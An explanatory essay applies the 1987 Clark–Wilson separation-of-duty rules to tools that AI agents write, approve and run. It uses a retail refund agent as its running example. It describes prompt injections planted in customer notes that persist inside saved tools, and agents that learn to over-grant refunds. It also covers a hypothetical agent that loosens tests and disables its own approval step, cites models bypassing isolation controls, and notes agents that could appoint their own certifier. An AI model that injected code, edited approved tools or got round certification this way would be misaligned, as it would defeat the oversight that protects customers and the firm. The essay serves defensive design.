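# Separating the rights to create, certify and run tools that AI agents write themselves

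## Tools that agents write for themselves, and the three rights over them

Separation of duty is a rule from bookkeeping and computer security that divides a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also sign the cheque. The rule has a new use now that AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, have begun to write their own programs, save them and reuse them as tools. Someone has to decide which agent may write such a program, who may approve it, and who may then use it on real orders, money or machinery. If one agent may do all three, its mistake can reach a customer's bank account without anyone else checking the program. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published rules against the same arrangement among human staff.

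### Agents, harnesses and tools

A large language model takes in text and returns text. By itself, it cannot remember anything between calls or take actions such as opening a file or sending a payment. The software around it, called the harness, provides the memory and carries out the actions. Model and harness together make an agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model receives a prompt, the harness carries out the action requested in the model's reply, and the result goes back to the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this outer layer the "scaffold" and places the safety constraints in it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats control mechanisms as a necessary condition, so software that puts no limits or checks on the model's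 actions does not count as a harness.

A tool is a program that the model can request by name. For example, if the harness offers a tool called read_order, the model can reply with that name and an order number. The harness checks that its rules allow the request, runs the program, and returns the record, so the model never accesses the database directly. Since an agent affects the world only through its tools, in practice much of controlling it is deciding which tools exist, who may call them, and on which data.

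Another layer of control is the sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, network hosts and processes a program can reach, whatever the program attempts. Gertler and colleagues point out that sandboxes and permission rules fail independently. A program inside a sound sandbox can still destroy the files there, even though nobody authorised it to.

### From throwaway code to a saved tool

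People still write many of the tools that agents use. According to *EvoSkill* (2026), most "skills", which are folders of instructions and helper scripts that an agent loads when it needs them, are still written by hand, even though the format is now widely used. But an agent that can write code can also make its own tools. When no tool exists for a task, it writes a short program, runs it, reads the output and moves on, and the code is lost when the session ends. When the same task comes up the next day, the agent has to work out the procedure again, which takes the same effort and gives it another chance to make a mistake.

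The remedy is to keep the version that worked. The agent names the program, describes its inputs and outputs, and saves it where later sessions can find it and call it by name. A program saved and reused this way is a self-written tool, whether the agent that wrote it or another agent calls it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* presents the practice as an ordinary benefit of giving agents a file system. The documentation for Nous Research's open-source *Hermes Agent* describes its skills as "procedural memory the agent creates and reuses", and the files are portable, so other agents can use them.

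A saved tool's code can also change while its name stays the same. *From Atomic Actions to Standard Operating Procedures* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts recurring sequences of steps from the records of an agent's past work, turns them into callable tools, then repeatedly merges, evaluates and prunes them.

The idea of agents writing their own tools dates from 2023. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent played the video game Minecraft and saved each working program to a library. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an expensive model wrote a Python function once so that a cheaper model could reuse it.

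### A production case: alarm triage at Amazon

Agents now write their own tools at work, and no longer only in games and puzzles, because it improves speed and consistency. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on the outbound dock of an Amazon fulfillment center, the last stop for packages before they leave. For example, a robotic station might be idle because a conveyor upstream has jammed. The agent follows a written procedure structured as a decision tree, with 44 decision points that each check the data (such as whether a metric has crossed its threshold) and 19 possible actions, from rerouting packages to shutting equipment down.

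In the original design, a sub-agent wrote fresh code for each question, which took 10 to 20 exchanges with the model. Most of this was repetition, because the questions and the interface to the data stayed the same. Kujanpää and colleagues moved the work to before deployment. For each decision point, the old sub-agent answers three sample cases, and the pipeline records its code, the data it saw and whether it answered correctly. A tool-making model reads that record and the written procedure, then writes a candidate program. The pipeline tests the candidate on a large set of cases with known answers. If it gets some wrong, a model writes a short diagnosis and the tool-making model rewrites the program, for at most three rounds. The candidate with the best score goes into the library.

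When the tool-making model that Amazon went on to use had only the written procedure, 75.7% of its attempts produced a program that passed every held-out test case. With the recorded trial runs and the repair rounds, 94.5% did. The written procedure left out details that a human reader fills in without noticing, such as field names and what to do with an empty value.

In production the tools cut the median time per alarm by 42%. On 1,500 historical alarms, the agent's error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one underlying model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The second drop is the 53% reduction that the abstract reports. Each drop amounts to about one alarm in a hundred. The gain came from removing improvisation: the sub-agent had sometimes queried a similar but different metric, or reached the right conclusion and then reported it wrongly. By the time of writing the tools had served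 more than 5,000 live alarms. This is a single application with favourable conditions: a written procedure, a stable interface and thousands of labelled cases. Still, the practice is likely to spread for these gains alone, since few businesses would turn down a faster agent that makes fewer errors.

### What persistence changes

A bad action happens once, but a bad tool does harm every time any agent that shares it calls it. The Amazon library is a mild example. When a tool fell short of a perfect score, it missed the same few edge cases each time, one to three out of roughly 200, whereas the errors in improvised code vary.

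When a tool is reused, a recurring fault leaves a trace in the logs, and one careful review can cover thousands of later calls, which is impossible with code that lasts for a single session. At Amazon, one data source silently changed its format from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75, and a monitoring agent caught the change because the tool's outputs shifted. Another tool passed its offline tests but returned "true" suspiciously often on live data, because the source counted all events to date, while the procedure referred only to those still active.

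A program that is harmless where one agent wrote it can also be dangerous where another agent finds it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) centre their survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, on the problem that legitimate stored material becomes unsafe when it is later used beyond the conditions under which it was valid. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested for this by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in a pair was innocent, for instance unpacking an archive file into a folder, and the agent could save a tool for it. The second might involve an archive containing a hostile file path that makes a careless unpacking program write outside the folder. Averaged over eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of those failures the saved tool itself had the flaw; in the rest the tool was sound, but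 the agent applied it without a necessary check. The models are from 2025 and earlier, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones. The mechanism is not tied to weak models, though, because an unpacking program without a path check works correctly until it is given an archive with a hostile path.

An agent that later calls the tool may not read its code either. *EvoSkill* describes a common skill format in which scripts run without their code entering the model's context window, the text that the model has before it. This saves money, but it also means that an agent may call another agent's program after reading only a name and a description.

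Persistence matters most when an agent is under attack. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. If the agent saves nothing, the damage stops when the session ends. But Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can write the injection into a new tool, where it stays even if the attacker has no further access. All 40 attack payloads they tried on the self-modification pathway of the Hermes framework persisted.

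### The rights to create, certify and run

Three rights govern a tool that an agent writes for itself. The right to create covers writing and changing the tool's code. The right to certify covers judging the tool valid under a stated policy. After certification, the tool is entered in a registry, a step called admission. The registry lists the tools that agents may call, who may call each one, and on which data. The right to run covers calling the tool on live data, and is not needed to test a draft on invented records.

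A principal is any holder of a right, whether a person, a service or one running instance of an agent. A principal's grant is the set of rights it holds at a given time. A grant is bundled if it includes two or more of the three rights over the same tool.

Agents that improve themselves tend to hold all three rights, to create, certify and run their tools. Lin and colleagues observe that the agent that generates the tools also has to validate them, a circularity that does not arise when the tools come from outside. Early systems already had versions of this problem. In Voyager, a second instance of GPT-4 judged from the state of the game whether the program had achieved its task, so it checked the outcome but not the code. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the model that wrote a function also wrote its tests, and when a test failed at that stage, the model corrected the test's call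 and left the function unchanged. The stakes were low, because mistakes in tasks such as logic puzzles lose no one money. At Amazon, one model writes the tools offline, another calls them, and people decide which ones go into production, because Kujanpää and colleagues cannot yet guarantee that the automatic checks would catch every failure.

Chen and colleagues argue that a tool's local success is evidence that it is useful, but that permission to use it more widely must come from another source.

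### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. Its engineers have given the agent two tools. The read_order tool returns the record of one order, including any note the customer left, and pay_refund sends a stated sum to a customer. One week a lorry breaks down and 300 parcels arrive late. Company policy is to refund the delivery fee for late parcels, but never to refund more than the customer paid or to refund the same item twice. The agent handles the first dozen orders one at a time, then writes batch_refund, which takes a list of order numbers, reads each record, works out the sum due and pays it. Once the agent saves the program, any of the retailer's agents can process a list of any length with a single call.

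A sandbox can keep batch_refund away from the payroll files, but the program needs both the order records and the payment service to do its job, and that same access lets it issue wrong refunds. Capabilities can restrict access more finely. A capability is an unforgeable token that permits stated operations on a named resource, such as reading the 300 late orders and no others. A program without a token for payments cannot pay anyone. A content hash lets a harness check that the code it is about to run is the code that was approved. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the program's exact text, and in practice any edit, even of one character, changes it. The harness stores the hash at approval and compares it with a new one before running the program.

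Now let the agent that wrote batch_refund also approve it and run it on live orders. Several things can go wrong:

- The payment service is slow to answer, the program tries again, and both payments go through. The agent had tested its work on five orders, on a day when the service was quick. Its tests share its blind spots, since it wrote them with the same picture of the job in mind.
- A customer's note contains a sentence addressed to the agent, claiming that orders from a certain address qualify for a full refund without checks. The agent reads the note while it is writing the program and adds the exception. The session ends and the exception stays, for every agent that calls the tool.
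- The agent turns a bad habit into a rule. In one simulated run by Shao and colleagues, a service agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on associated refunds with good ratings. That lesson sat in the agent's memory. Written into batch_refund, it would apply to whole lists of orders at once.
- Another agent finds batch_refund in the registry and uses it for returned goods, where the sum due depends on what the customer actually sent back. The program has no such check because late parcels never needed one.
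- The agent edits the program after approving it. Gertler and colleagues describe the general form of this, in which a tool changes after vetting and keeps the trust it had, and they sketch a longer slide: an agent loosens a test, gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval step that governed the tool. No single step need look like a loss of control. The sequence is hypothetical, although they also cite OpenAI's report that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal evaluations in July 2026.
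- The order database starts to store prices in cents where it used to store euros, and a delivery fee of 4.99 becomes a refund of 499. A second principal would not have caught this at approval, because the program was correct on the day it passed. Only a check at the time of the call, such as a ceiling on each payment, would stop the money.

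## The Clark–Wilson rules applied to an agent that writes programs

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published their rules in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Most work on computer security at the time concerned military secrets. The US Department of Defense's standard for trusted systems, the "Orange Book", dealt mainly with who may read what, whereas businesses care more about whether their records are right. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprinted the paper with objections from specialists who met in October 1987 to test it, and a reply from Clark and Wilson. The rules assume human staff who use programs that other people wrote. An agent that writes a program in the middle of its work and calls it an hour later does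 not quite fit that assumption, but most of the rules still apply.

### Rules from bookkeeping

The paper's two main ideas are older than computers. One is the well-formed transaction, which lets a clerk change the records only in set ways that keep them correct. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and fixed a mistake by adding a correcting entry, so any sign of erasure pointed to fraud. Double-entry bookkeeping adds a cross-check, because every change has two parts that must match. Whoever writes a cheque makes an entry in the cash account and another under accounts payable. If either is missing, anyone who adds up the books can find that they do not balance.

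Balanced books show that the records agree with each other, which Clark and Wilson call internal consistency. External consistency, which means that the records agree with the world, is harder to achieve. A clerk can order goods from a company that does not exist, record their arrival, record the invoice and pay it, and the books will still balance. The fraud can be detected only by checking the warehouse for the goods, which a computer cannot do. Firms therefore protect external consistency indirectly, through separation of duty. One person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth releases the money, so faking a delivery requires several people to collude.

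Clark and Wilson apply the same idea to the programs that change the records. Their most basic rule of separation is that a person who may create or certify a well-formed transaction may not execute it, at least on production data. So at least two people must act before a new way of changing the records comes into use. Clark and Wilson acknowledge that the method fails if those people collude. Choosing at random who performs which step makes collusion riskier.

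### The nine rules

Clark and Wilson name four parts of a system. A constrained data item (CDI) is data whose integrity the policy protects, such as a ledger. An unconstrained data item (UDI) is data that may hold anything, such as user input that no program has checked yet. A transformation procedure (TP), the formal version of the well-formed transaction, is a program that takes CDIs from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure (IVP) checks whether the CDIs are valid at the time it runs, much as an auditor does.

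"Valid" means whatever the organisation's own policy requires. The certification rules, numbered C1 to C5, call for a judgement that some program or list meets that policy. The enforcement rules, E1 to E4, are checks that the system makes by itself at every use, and they stay the same from one application to the next. Three of the nine protect internal consistency:

- **C1.** The verification procedures must really establish that all the CDIs are valid at the time of the check.
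- **C2.** Someone must certify that each TP, if it starts from valid data, leaves valid data behind. The certificate names the data it covers, in a relation of the form (TP, list of CDIs).
- **E1.** The system keeps these relations and lets nothing change a CDI except a TP with a certificate for that CDI.

Together they support an argument by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows that each case carries over to the next. Suppose an IVP has just found the data valid, and call this state S₀. Every program that runs after that is a certified TP, so by C2 it turns a valid state Sₙ into another valid state, Sₙ₊₁. The data therefore stays valid after any sequence of certified programs. This means a certifier has to examine each program only once and doesn't have to examine the different orders in which people might run them.

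The argument assumes that only certified programs change the data, which E1 is meant to ensure. A single write by anything else can leave the data invalid, and the certificates then guarantee nothing, since each covers only what a program does to valid data. A footnote in the paper adds that programs must run one at a time, or appear to, because the data may be invalid halfway through a TP. The induction also assumes that validity for each program implies validity for the whole system, which becomes a problem when tools work in combination.

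Three more rules bring in the users and, with them, external consistency:

- **E2.** The system keeps a second list of relations, of the form (user, TP, list of CDIs), and runs a program only if the combination is on the list.
- **C3.** Someone must certify that this list respects separation of duty.
- **E3.** The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP.

The last three cover the log, raw input and the lists themselves:

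- **C4.** Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct later what it did.
- **C5.** A TP that takes in a UDI must either make a valid change or make none, whatever the input contains.
- **E4.** Only a principal with the right to certify a program may change the lists that connect it to users and data, and that principal may not run it.

An ordinary file permission connects a user to a file, so someone with write access can write anything there. E2 adds the program to this relation, so an entry such as (clerk 7, post_invoice, [accounts payable]) lets clerk 7 change accounts payable only in the ways that post_invoice allows. Clark and Wilson concede that E2 makes E1 formally redundant, but they keep both for clarity and convenience. Keeping both is useful for self-written tools, because deciding which data a program is fit to handle is separate from deciding which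 agents may call it, and the two decisions are often made at different times.

### The refund agent under the rules

The table shows how the model could apply to batch_refund, the agent's program for repaying delivery fees on late parcels.

| Part of the model | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| CDI | The order records, the refund ledger, the payment account, the log and the registry of tools |
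| UDI | Customers' notes, the order numbers in a request, and the source text of batch_refund before admission |
| TP | The engineers' read_order and pay_refund, batch_refund once it is in the registry, and the admission procedure |
| IVP | A nightly job that compares the refund ledger with the bank's statement and the order records |
| User | The agent instance that calls the tool |
| C1 | A certifier confirms that the nightly job would catch a double refund or one above the price paid |
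| C2 | A certifier judges batch_refund valid for late parcels and records (batch_refund, [late-parcel orders, refund ledger, payment account]) |
| C3 | A certifier checks that the instance that wrote batch_refund has no right to run it |
| C4 | A certifier confirms that batch_refund logs each order number, sum, reason and caller, and cannot edit earlier entries |
| C5 | A certifier confirms that batch_refund rejects any malformed order number, and that admission accepts or rejects any source text |
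| E1 | The harness refuses to run batch_refund on orders for returned goods, which its certificate does not cover |
| E2 | The registry holds (refund agent 2, batch_refund, [the 300 late orders, refund ledger, payment account]) |
| E3 | Each instance has its own credential, which the harness checks at every call |
| E4 | Only the certifier can change the registry's entries for batch_refund, and the certifier cannot call the tool |

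The least familiar entries are the source text as a UDI and the registry as a CDI, but both ideas came up in 1987. The workshop's auditing group (in Katzke and Ruthberg) observed that a TP early in its life can count as a UDI, and proposed promoting it to production through a procedure like the one in C5. Another group classed finished TPs as CDIs. In the same volume, William Shockley, of the computer firm Gemini, worked out the stages in a design. A programmer writes the program as a UDI. A certifier has it copied into a workspace where certifiers can read it but not alter it, and then uses a trusted program to install it. If the retailer follows this design, the text of batch_refund cannot change between being read and being admitted.

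C5 is easy to satisfy for a customer number, since a program can accept only seven-digit inputs. Source text is much harder to check because it could be any program, including one with a comment addressed to a model that reviews code. Computability theory rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether that program would ever pay the same refund twice.

C5 requires less than that. Making no change is always an acceptable response, so the admission procedure may refuse any text that nobody has shown to be sound, including many that are good. It must treat a check that runs out of time as a refusal. The retailer loses some useful tools, but tools it could not assess cannot change its ledger.

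The admission procedure is a TP whose job is to keep the registry valid, so it doesn't have to understand refunds. Valid could mean that every entry has a certificate for its exact text, signed by a principal with the right to certify it, and that the entry lists no data beyond what the certificate allows. Comparing a content hash and checking a signature is a small, fixed task, so someone can certify the admission program once and then leave it unchanged. The certifier has to judge whether a tool handles refunds correctly, and if the certifier is wrong, the admission procedure will still enter the bad tool in the registry.

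Biba's older model, from 1977, handles raw input more bluntly. It ranks data by integrity and stops a program that has read low-ranking data from writing to anything higher, so an agent that had read a customer's note could not then write a refund tool. That would keep planted instructions out of batch_refund, but it would also block most legitimate work, since an order begins as something a customer typed. Biba relies on a security officer or an exempt "trusted process" to upgrade data. Clark and Wilson call this unrealistic, because taking in data is the most common thing a system does. They instead certify the particular programs that turn UDIs into CDIs. This is still a kind of exemption, but it is limited to a named program and a stated list of data. Shockley and Theodore Lee both showed that an extended version of Biba's scheme could enforce most of the Clark–Wilson rules, so the two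 models are less opposed than Clark and Wilson suggested in 1987.

### Objections from the first readers

The workshop's assurance group, which studied how people could come to trust such a system, complained that "valid" was far too vague. If it meant only that the books balance, a user could corrupt the accounts at will and keep them balanced. The refund ledger could likewise match the payment account exactly while the agent refunded customers whose parcels had arrived on time. Clark and Wilson largely conceded the point. In their reply, printed in Katzke and Ruthberg, they accepted that "framework" might be a better word than "model". So the induction argument guarantees only what the retailer has written into its definition of a valid refund.

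The group also doubted that verification procedures add much protection, because programmers would probably write an IVP as a mirror image of the specification for the TP it checks. Most specification errors are omissions, so the IVP would omit the same thing. Clark and Wilson replied that an IVP should check the data against the outside world as well as for internal consistency, and that a fraudster would have to subvert two separate procedures. They also agreed with a commenter that the only practical reason to have an IVP is distrust of the rest of the method. Requiring a fraudster to subvert two procedures is a good answer to fraud, but a second procedure helps less with honest omissions. If an agent writes both batch_refund and the nightly check, and overlooks the risk of a double payment, both programs will miss it. The bank's statement will still list two payments, because the bank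 records them independently.

Some duties depend on the data. A company may want one signature on a cheque for less than $1,000 and two on a larger one, and the assurance group doubted that anyone could certify a structure that shifts in this way. Clark and Wilson took up the point in a second paper, summarised in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). Their list of features for future systems includes separation of duty that the system works out as transactions proceed. The paper also says that certifying a program involves confirming both that the program does what its specification requires and that the specification matches the real process. An agent's tool can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, batch_refund might carry out an instruction to refund "late" parcels when nobody has said whether a parcel that the customer asked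 to delay is late.

Robert Jueneman of Computer Sciences Corporation raised the objection that bears most directly on agents. In the summary by Ruthberg and Polk, he argues that the 1987 paper was written with a single mainframe in mind, running jobs such as payroll and stock control, and that it left out program development. An agent that writes its own tools is developing programs during live operations. Jueneman proposed thirteen rules of his own, two of which require a way to verify that an object's contents have not changed and a way to trace the object to its originator. An agent's saved tools need both. He also held that the integrity of a process is a matter of probability, relative to a stated range of inputs. That describes a tool that passed 200 test cases better than rule C2's plain "valid" does.

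The assurance group asked for a worked example, warning that computer science was full of plausible proposals that had "collapsed utterly under the stress of actual use". William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, offered IBM's Advanced Administrative System as an example in Katzke and Ruthberg. By the late 1980s the system, begun in 1966, had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Murray maintained that it already followed all nine rules. This is respectable evidence that the rules can work at scale, though the system kept programmers out. The 66 people who attended the second workshop, in January 1989, still found no integrity model completely satisfactory. They agreed that more research was needed on separation of duty and on ways to implement the three-part relation of user, program and data.

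### When the approved program is an interpreter

An agent that writes code needs some way to run it, usually a shell, which carries out typed commands, or an interpreter for a language such as Python. Suppose the retailer's engineers enter a tool called run_python in the registry as a TP, with the order records and the payment account on its data list. This satisfies the wording of rule E1, because everything the agent writes runs through run_python, so every change to the ledger goes through a listed program. But the list no longer restricts which code can change the data. The agent can write a refund program, run it through run_python and delete it without anyone having certified it.

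The fault is in the certification, since E1 only requires the system to check requests against a list. C2 requires someone to establish that run_python leaves the data valid, and C5 requires this to hold for any text an agent might give it. Nobody could honestly certify that, because the text can be a program that makes any change at all. The rules therefore forbid the arrangement, but the prohibition depends on human judgement, and an engineer in a hurry can wrongly certify run_python with one line of configuration.

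Mainframes had similar back doors. Participants in the first workshop mentioned "superzapping", which bypasses an application's controls by going through the operating system and hardware beneath it. In the IBM system, as Murray describes it in Katzke and Ruthberg, programs were kept in a library separate from the data. Users had no function for altering a program, and the system could not execute data. An interpreter removes that last restriction, because the programs it runs are data.

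The workshop's group on granularity, or how large a TP should be, proposed some tests that run_python would fail. A TP should have a single well-defined function or a set of closely related ones, and a manager should be able to predict its effect from its name. Nobody should have to grant one privilege in order to grant another, but an agent given run_python to add up a column of figures also receives the power to pay customers.

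Other interpreters are harder to spot, such as a query tool that accepts any database command, or a version of batch_refund that evaluates a formula supplied by the caller to find the sum due. To identify them, the certifier can ask whether the caller's input only chooses among operations the certifier has seen or can introduce new ones.

Banning interpreters altogether would leave the agent unable to test a draft. Instead, the registry can use the third term of the relation to restrict the interpreter to invented data, with the entry (refund agent, run_python, [invented orders]). The agent can then experiment freely, and anything it produces is a UDI. Another option is a small refund language whose programs can only select late orders and propose a sum. If the interpreter itself enforces every limit in the policy, a certifier can cover all possible inputs at once.

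### Certification at an agent's pace

Clark and Wilson expected certification to be mostly manual, with some help from automated aids, and they noted that someone must repeat it after every change to a program. This is manageable in an office where programs rarely change. But if the retailer's agents save ten new tools a day and revise each one twice, at an hour per review, that makes thirty hours of reviewing every day. A system that keeps merging and pruning its library, like the one Ding and colleagues describe, adds to the load because no earlier certificate covers a merged tool. With so much to review, the firm will be tempted to let the agents certify their own work.

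The rules don't require a person to do the certifying. Clark and Wilson explained in their reply that by certification they meant any procedure acceptable in the context, so tests, proofs and a reviewing model could qualify if they establish enough. But even a reviewer faster than a person has to start again whenever the code changes.

As a more lasting remedy, the 1987 paper proposes moving as much of the burden as possible from certification to enforcement. Its example is a requirement that programs run in a certain order. Programmers usually write that check into each program, which hides the policy and risks losing the check whenever the program is revised. If the system instead enforces the order as an explicit rule, the rule remains when the code changes.

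The retailer can do the same with refunds. If the payment service itself refuses a second refund for the same item and any refund above the price paid, no version of batch_refund can break those limits. Someone has to certify these checks once, and the reviewer of each new version can then concentrate on what the service cannot check, such as whether the program has picked the right customers.

Murray's account in Katzke and Ruthberg describes how IBM moved from advising managers about conflicting authority to blocking it in the system. Auditors had found users with combinations of authority that no one person should hold. The developers considered this a matter for the users' managers, but there were soon too many conflicting pairs of transactions for any manager to know. IBM therefore asked the owner of each transaction to name the others that were incompatible with it, and recorded the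 answers in a table called the conflict matrix. At first, managers used the matrix only as guidance. When later audits still found too many exceptions, IBM had the system refuse conflicting grants, and only a few security administrators could override it.

Murray concluded that a system can and must enforce rule C3. People still decided whether each pair of transactions conflicted, but only once, and the machine checked every grant. A harness could treat bundled grants the same way and refuse to give an agent instance the right to run a tool that it wrote. Clark and Wilson were more cautious: they accepted that a system could check whether it had assigned two duties to separate sets of users, but thought people would usually have to judge whether the separation was sufficient, because a computer cannot tell whose motives conflict.

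Enforcement can also be too rigid. Murray recalls that when applications on the IBM system had fixed rules about who could hold which authorities, exceptions soon turned up. Managers innocently got around the rules by giving one person two user accounts, which left the controls confused. An engineer whose refund agent keeps being refused can get around the refusal just as easily by starting a second instance under another name.

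### Who certifies the admission procedure

Admission is a TP, so rule C2 requires someone to certify it. If the agent may submit any kind of tool, it may submit a new admission procedure, perhaps one that skips the signature check for small edits to save time. Once that procedure is in use, the agent can admit whatever it writes next, regardless of who formally holds the right to certify. Protecting the registry's file from the agent does not help if a tool the agent wrote can have the registry on its data list. And if the retailer appoints a second certifier to approve changes to the admission procedure, it must still decide who certifies the program that records those approvals.

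The assurance group found circular dependencies of this kind in the original rules. C3 requires someone to certify the list of who may do what, while E4 restricts who may change that list, so each could end up depending on the other. The database of user identities had the same problem, because the program that maintains it relies on that database to identify who is making a change. According to the group's report in Katzke and Ruthberg, such circles defeat the induction argument because they leave it without a first case. The auditing group wanted to drop E4 as an instance of E2, since a TP would have to change the lists anyway, but permission to change the lists would then depend on the lists themselves.

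Lee took up the problem under the heading "Who Watches the Watchers?" and proposed four rules for the people who administer the system:

- Nobody may change their own authorisation.
- Nobody may authorise the installation or modification of a transaction that they can run.
- Nobody may authorise a transaction that they are not competent to understand or that lies outside their jurisdiction.
- Nobody may alter or destroy audit records.

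All four rules make sense for agents, especially the third, since a reviewing model may approve code it cannot understand. But a program has to apply these rules, and someone has to certify that program. Lee's answer was to do this when the system is first set up, under a rule that requires two people. The auditing group similarly thought that the procedure for promoting programs would probably have to be part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that all other protection depends on.

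Both answers stop the regress by placing the last certifier outside the system it governs. The induction argument likewise starts from a state that someone has checked independently. For the refund agent, the harness, the admission procedure, the list of certifiers and the keys that verify their signatures must be kept where neither the agent nor its tools can write, and people must change them by a separate route. The group on identity verification described updates to operating software as "external" TPs that escape the system's own checks and therefore need more human diligence.

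The agent's reach includes indirect routes, since it might be able to edit a code library that the admission procedure loads or the policy document that a reviewing model consults. If the retailer also uses agents to maintain the harness, each change those agents propose to the harness is an external transaction in this sense, even if it looks routine.

The power to create principals needs the same protection. Clark and Wilson point out in their reply that people, not user accounts, commit fraud, and that a computer cannot detect whether two accounts belong to the same person. Their solution is to require two people to register each user. Without a similar control, an agent that can start new instances and give them credentials could appoint its own certifier, and every entry in the registry would still appear to respect separation of duty.

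## The five ways to divide creating, certifying and running

Clark and Wilson's most basic rule bars anyone who creates or certifies a program from running it on live data. This separates two of the three possible pairs of rights, but the rule doesn't bar the creator from also certifying the program.

If each right over a tool has a single holder, there are five ways to divide the three rights. One party can hold all three, three parties can hold one each, or one party can hold any two while another holds the third, which accounts for the other three ways. The table names each division and shows how it would look for batch_refund.

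| Division | Who does what with batch_refund | Under the 1987 rule |
|---|---|---|
| All together | Agent 1 writes, approves and runs it | Forbidden |
| Author certifies | Agent 1 writes and approves it, agent 2 runs it | Allowed |
| Author runs | Agent 1 writes and runs it, a reviewer approves it | Forbidden |
| Certifier runs | Agent 1 writes it, agent 2 approves and runs it | Forbidden |
| All apart | Agent 1 writes it, a reviewer approves it, agent 2 runs it | Allowed |

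A retailer may let several agents run the tool. The test for each agent is whether it also wrote or approved the program.

It is not always obvious who the runner is. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who asked for the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. In the refund example, these are the agent, a manager, the harness and the payment service. For separation, the runner is whoever decides to call the tool and picks the orders. If agent 1 writes batch_refund and tells agent 2 which orders to run it on, and agent 2 simply obeys, agent 1 has in effect run its own tool. A harness that checks only agent 2's credential will not detect this. Surapani and colleagues connect such cases to the confused deputy,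 an old security problem in which an intermediary acts with authority that the original requester may not have.

### What each division stops

When one agent holds all three rights, the division provides no protection. A double payment, or an exception that a customer planted with a note, can reach the payment service through a program that only its author has read. The agent can also edit the program after certifying it, and a content hash doesn't prevent this because the agent can certify the new hash.

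An author that can certify the tool but not run it cannot move money by itself. It has to wait for agent 2 to call batch_refund, and agent 2 chooses the orders. Agent 2 might also notice a strange result, such as a total far above 300 delivery fees. But only the author has examined the code, so the missing guard against double payment and the planted exception both remain in the certified tool. Cai and colleagues used this structure in their experiments.

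A separate reviewer makes a bigger difference. If agent 1 writes and runs the tool but another person or model approves it, the reviewer can notice that orders from one address skip the usual checks, and can ask what happens when the payment service is slow. The hash is now an effective check on edits, because agent 1 cannot approve its own. However, the reviewer can still miss problems, and agent 1 still chooses the inputs. It could run the approved program on returned goods unless the harness enforces the list of data in the certificate.

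Having the certifier run the tool also puts a second party between the author and the ledger, but an agent that runs the tool is poorly suited to certifying it. Agent 2 has a queue of refunds to clear, so it has a reason to approve the tool quickly. It also reads customers' notes, and a note claiming that agent 1's tools need no further checks could influence its approval. A certifier that never handles live orders would not see that note. If agent 2 notices a flaw it could exploit, it can approve the tool and then exploit the flaw. The one advantage is that agent 2 knows exactly what it intends to do with the tool and can test it for that purpose.

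When three different parties hold the three rights, an attacker who controls one of them cannot both get a bad program approved and choose what it runs on. Amazon's alarm system comes close to this arrangement. The weakness is that the runner, Agent 2, did not write or review batch_refund and may know only its name and description, so it is the party most likely to misuse it on returned goods. Shao and colleagues saw agents misuse sound tools in this way. A harness that refuses any order outside the certificate fixes this, but separating the rights further does not.

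None of the five helps when the order database switches from euros to cents after approval.

### The gap in the 1987 rule

Clark and Wilson's rule does not guarantee that changing the set of certified programs requires at least two people, although they explain the rule by saying that it does.

Suppose agent 1 may create and certify tools but not run them, as the rule allows. It writes a new version of batch_refund and signs a certificate for it. The admission procedure checks the signature and the hash, and since both are valid, it replaces the old version in the registry. Agent 1 has now changed the set of certified programs on its own. A second party is needed only to run the new program, and so change the ledger.

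That is still some protection, but much less than it sounds. Agent 2 already calls batch_refund every morning, so it will run the changed version the next day without having to agree to the change or know about it. A clerk on a 1980s mainframe would have been in the same position if a programmer had replaced the invoice program overnight. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, the person who records a delivery is supposed to look at the goods, so recording a false delivery requires an accomplice. Running a program doesn't require looking at its code. A dishonest author who can also certify tools therefore needs only an unsuspecting user, and a tool in daily use already has many of them.

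In the rule's defence, Clark and Wilson seem to have meant it as a minimum, since they present it as the most basic rule of separation and rule C3 lets a firm require more. A human clerk who knows the business may also object when the totals look wrong, but an agent that calls a tool by name and passes on its summary is a weaker check.

A ban on certifying one's own programs would close the gap. Combined with the 1987 rule, it would permit only the division that gives each of the three rights to a different party. That division is also the most expensive, because every new tool needs three parties. A firm that can't afford three has to decide which two rights to combine, and for agents the usual choice is one that Clark and Wilson forbid.

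### When the author runs the approved tool

An agent usually writes a tool for its current task. Someone else approves the tool, and the agent then runs it. This breaks the 1987 rule even if the review is excellent.

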